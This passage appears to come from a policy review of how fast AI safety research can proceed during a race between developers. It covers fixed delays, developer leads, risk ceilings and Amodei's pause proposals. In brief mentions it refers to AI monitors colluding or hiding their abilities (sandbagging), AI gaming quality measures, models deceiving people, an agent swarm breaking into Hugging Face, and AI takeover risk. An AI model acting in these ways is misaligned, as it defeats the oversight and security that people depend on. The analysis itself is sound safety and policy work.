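Some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen within a critical period of six to twelve months, once AI is capable enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, rejects the forecast's assumption that alignment research will speed up simply because AI becomes more capable. It argues that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

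This claim seems too strong for well-defined research problems, where capable agents have already produced results within days. It is more plausible for the steps between a research result and a change in what a company does.

Hobbhahn gives several examples of safety work that stays slow even when labour is cheap. Improvements to hardware or physical security can take months or years. A company may need as long to change its habits from those of a start-up to something closer to a military organisation's. If a safety method requires large-scale training, the people working on it have to secure compute that other teams also want.

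AI can quickly prepare options for decisions about releases and compute, but the people responsible still have to agree. More compute would ease the competition for chips only if other teams did not immediately find uses for it. A more promising approach is for a company to decide in advance who may stop a release, what evidence they need to do so, and how much compute safety work will receive.

Outside review also takes time. According to *An alignment journal coming soon*, peer review of alignment research is fragmented, some kinds of work lack suitable reviewers, and existing institutions move too slowly, mainly because of inertia. The White House Accord's outside audits and board committees would add to this time. A developer could save time by letting its own AI approve the work, but it would lose the independent judgement that makes outside review useful. Hiring and briefing auditors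 early would save time without that loss.

### Preparing before the model arrives

Hobbhahn proposes that developers build safety procedures that each new model can be plugged into as soon as it is ready. For example, to use a model to monitor other AI systems, a developer would first prepare tests for collusion and serious misalignment, and a way to check whether the model is hiding its abilities. The developer would also automate the search for weaknesses in its own systems. When the model was ready, the developer would run the tests and, if the model passed, start using it immediately.

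Preparation lets a developer do part of F early, when it delays nothing. If a developer completed two of the three months of fixed work before the model existed, the remaining work would take 1.9 months with tenfold labour instead of 3.9. That saves two months, whereas adding more labour without this preparation could save at most 0.9.

People can also write research proposals for AI to carry out later. Hobbhahn thinks this is better suited to projects that many agents can work on in parallel than to projects in which each step depends on the last. Agents may produce thousands of their own proposals, so researchers also need quality measures that let them choose quickly and are hard for AI to game.

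Hobbhahn expects AI that matches the best human safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. Its purpose is to provide a head start of at least a few months, so that each system can immediately help make the next one safer. But developers can prepare only for problems they foresee. If a new model fails in an unexpected way, they have to find, test and check a remedy after the model exists.

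## Whether the remaining time fits inside a developer's lead

The example programme from the previous section contains three months of work that extra labour cannot shorten and nine months that it can. With k times as much labour, the programme takes 3 + 9/k months, and a leading developer can finish it and still be first if its lead is at least that long. A six-month lead is enough with three times the labour, and a four-month lead is enough with nine times. A two-month lead is never enough, because the fixed work alone takes three months.

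Cheap labour also helps rivals catch up. If capability research speeds up in proportion to labour^0.4, as in the earlier favourable case, ten times as much labour makes rivals 2.5 times as fast. A lead that would have lasted six months then lasts only 2.4 months. The last column of the table shows the lead the developer needs, measured in months at rivals' original speed.

| Labour available to everyone | Months the programme takes | Lead needed at the old speed |
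|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 19.5 |

Once labour exceeds about 4.5 times the starting amount, the lead the developer needs starts to grow again, because rivals keep getting faster while the fixed work still takes three months. Doing some of the fixed work in advance helps more than adding labour. If the developer did two of the three months of fixed work in advance, the lead it needed with ten times the labour would fall from 9.8 months to 4.8.

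### How far ahead the leaders are

Most published estimates of AI leads compare countries rather than developers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses two such estimates from the AI Futures Project. The project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's AI stopped advancing.

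If the leader halted, the rival would probably need longer than its current lag to catch up, because it learns from the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. Together, the two estimates imply that the rival would advance at a third to two-thirds of its present pace if the leader halted.

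For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue for estimating the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They consider distillation especially important because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

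Other estimates fall in a similar range. Brookings, a think tank, puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and evasion of export controls. This lead is a goal rather than a measurement, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies.

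The leads between the top American companies are harder to estimate. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm's internal capabilities are often private, so rivals and outsiders may see only what it has deployed. Yet these leads matter most to a company deciding alone. A lead of four to eight months over China is of little use to an American company whose American rival is a few weeks behind, unless the two slow down together.

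A lead measured in months may also miss a country's other advantages, such as computing power. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but by several years in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models.

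On those figures, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's pace with 29 percent of its compute. It could therefore spend its whole lead on safety without falling behind, then rebuild the lead afterwards. This would fail if China pooled its laboratories' compute and the United States did not, an objection Parrack considers. It would also fail if China could copy American models or algorithms overnight, in which case Parrack calls the American lead illusory. Parrack counts time to improve security as one benefit of slowing down.

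### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government that wanted companies to use their lead for safety might promise the public that the danger will never exceed some level and that the work will not take so long that a rival takes over. Lifland and colleagues propose a version of the first promise, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's existential risk and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month. Gan asks whether a government can keep both promises when it doesn't know how productive safety research is.

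The calculation uses the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's model of racing labs, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. The hazard can be at most 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The leader can delay by at most 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. This limit applies to every stage of development because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them. The leader therefore has 18 + 12 = 30 months.

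Without any safety knowledge, just having the final system in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and at this rate a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. To meet the limit, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

Safety research lowers the hazard fastest when it gets all of the lab's compute. That is 20 times its usual 5 percent share, but because of the diminishing returns described earlier, learning is only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving of the hazard then takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.

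If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes at least 17.2 months and can be done within the 30-month deadline. At half that productivity, it would take at least 34 months and miss the deadline. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed level, the lab cannot keep both promises, however it arranges the work.

### Doing the safety work first

Being above 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, because a lab that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final system. Gan therefore works out a plan in which the lab stops capability research for a year and gives all its compute to safety. The lab then follows the full-speed development path it would have taken without the pause, exactly one year late.

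The second stage is feasible because compute keeps growing. After a year the lab has four times as many chips, so it can follow the old path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the other seven-eighths for safety. This plan meets both commitments if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. If it is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, nobody knows whether another plan would work.

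At a productivity of 0.69, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, a milder version with 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

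A shorter lead makes the plan harder to carry out. The next table applies Gan's formulas to leads of four and eight months, which are the AI Futures Project's estimates, and to the one-year lead that Gan uses. Productivity is scaled so that the assumed value is 1.

| Delay allowed | No plan works if productivity is below | Doing safety first works if productivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
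| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |

With four months available, the plan narrowly fails at the assumed productivity. The promise can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on whether a government counts how far behind the rival is now or how long the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

More productive research could make the delay unnecessary. By the same formulas, if research were 1.5 times as productive as assumed, a lab could stay under the limit without slowing down by moving all its customers' compute to safety. At 3.1 times, it could do so with its usual 5 percent safety share. If AI labour made each unit of safety compute as effective as ten, a safety share of about 13 percent would be enough. These results support the view that cheap safety research can keep developers safe in a race.

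The outlook is worse if AI labour also makes capability compute ten times as effective. Full-speed development then takes 7.9 months, and the lab has to delay it by about 1.6 months even if it uses all the chips that capability research doesn't need for safety research. Its rivals also move 3.2 times as fast, so a lead of four to eight months shrinks to between 1.3 and 2.5 months. The delay would fit within most leads in that range, but the lab would have little time to spare and no chips left to serve customers.

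### Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research

All of these results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan derives a value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict limits on risk could cut a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. That figure is based on a forecast rather than on any record of what safety research has achieved.

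The experiments with automated researchers don't supply the missing number. Chen and colleagues measured how far training methods closed the gap on benchmarks for deception and other failures, but nobody knows how much a better deception score on a small model would lower the monthly chance of losing control of a much more capable one. An AI that made safety research ten times cheaper per paper might double the productivity of that research in Gan's sense, or hardly change it.

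The productivity required also depends on whether earlier safety knowledge stays useful. For the main results, Gan assumes that whatever researchers learn from the first system protects equally well against every later one. If half of that protection is lost by the end of takeoff, doing safety first requires higher productivity than assumed.

Delay is a poor substitute for safety research that achieves less than expected. A rule that keeps the hazard under Gan's limit by slowing development uses 25 months of lead if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns increase the risk of catastrophe. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous systems in use.

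When a leader uses its lead also matters. Most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes near the end, but a month's pause with the usual safety share reduces the total hazard most at the start, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger for longer. After month 15.9, such a pause increases the total hazard, because the current system is already dangerous and little later danger remains to reduce.

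Delaying a pause could be justified if AI researchers improve over time. If safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff and half of early knowledge became obsolete, a 12-month pause would reduce risk most if it began in month 9.2. The remaining risk would be 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. This gain is small and depends on forecasting both changes correctly.

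The limit on monthly danger still allows a high total risk. A lab that stayed exactly at 4.92 percent for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plans are much safer because the monthly danger reaches the limit only at the end. A limit on total risk over the whole period would be easier for the public to interpret.

The 57-fold reduction depends equally on the scenario. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent instead of 75, and the limit and the productivity of research stayed the same, the hazard would have to fall only about fourfold. That would take about six months with all compute on safety.

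### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

Amodei's essay of September 2026 combines the two quantities in Gan's calculation, productive research and extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

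Two developments persuaded Amodei that investing more in safety was no longer enough without slower progress. AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. If so, less time remains before dangerous systems arrive than the extra year or two he wants, and companies would have to create most of that extra time by slowing down.

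Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access, common standards and speed limits in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei doesn't ask any company to use up its lead alone, because he expects coordination to preserve the companies' commercial positions as well as the American lead.

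In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

Lifland, by contrast, believes that reaching very low risk requires many years. An American lead of months would then be too short, and slowing down only in the United States would not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States should, in Lifland's view, resume as slowly as it could without losing. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover,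 and would use it to prepare a more lasting agreement.

The disagreement is largely about how productive safety research would be. If it were at least as productive as Gan assumes, a year of it would achieve a great deal. At a quarter of that productivity, Gan calculates 52 months, which is closer to Lifland's view. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the available evidence can't settle the disagreement, but the possibility that the research is unproductive is a good reason not to rely on a national lead alone.

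Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. In a newsletter post about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares the embedded evaluators, work only because governments can impose serious penalties. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who worry instead that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from competition.

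Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the idea that careful management can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, a "race to the top". Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate and so thinks racing ahead to spread them is not worthwhile.

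### What companies have given up so far

Companies' own delays are one indication of how much of a lead they are willing to give up. Anthropic announced two delays with the second essay. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

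Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so a company can announce a delay of several weeks and lose only a few days of its lead.

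Amodei proposes that the law set a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to postpone the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. The longer delay would fit within the estimated lead over China. It would also be long enough for the example programme if there were 4.5 to 18 times as much labour.

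The wait would also give safety research an advantage that a general fall in the price of labour does not. As Amodei words it, companies could not use the new model to make future models more capable, but they could use it for safety research. Each new generation of automated researchers would then work on safety for two or three months before working on capabilities.

Anthropic's restraint has limits. Karpf observes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public. But Parekh reports that the shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the waiting period. This suggests that investors did not see the delays as a serious loss, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

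OpenAI's delays came after things had gone wrong. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a release that OpenAI cancelled over safety concerns, and estimates that these setbacks delayed at least one company by weeks to months. Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might slow developers little or not at all. In Han and colleagues' race, such setbacks reduce the speed advantage of skipping precautions. For example, a developer that saves three months by skipping precautions and then loses three months to forced pauses has saved no time overall.

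This is one of the more hopeful arguments about races, because it gives even a selfish developer a reason to be careful. But it applies only to failures that appear early and the developer survives. It also assumes that precautions would have prevented the setbacks, which OpenAI's experience alone cannot prove.
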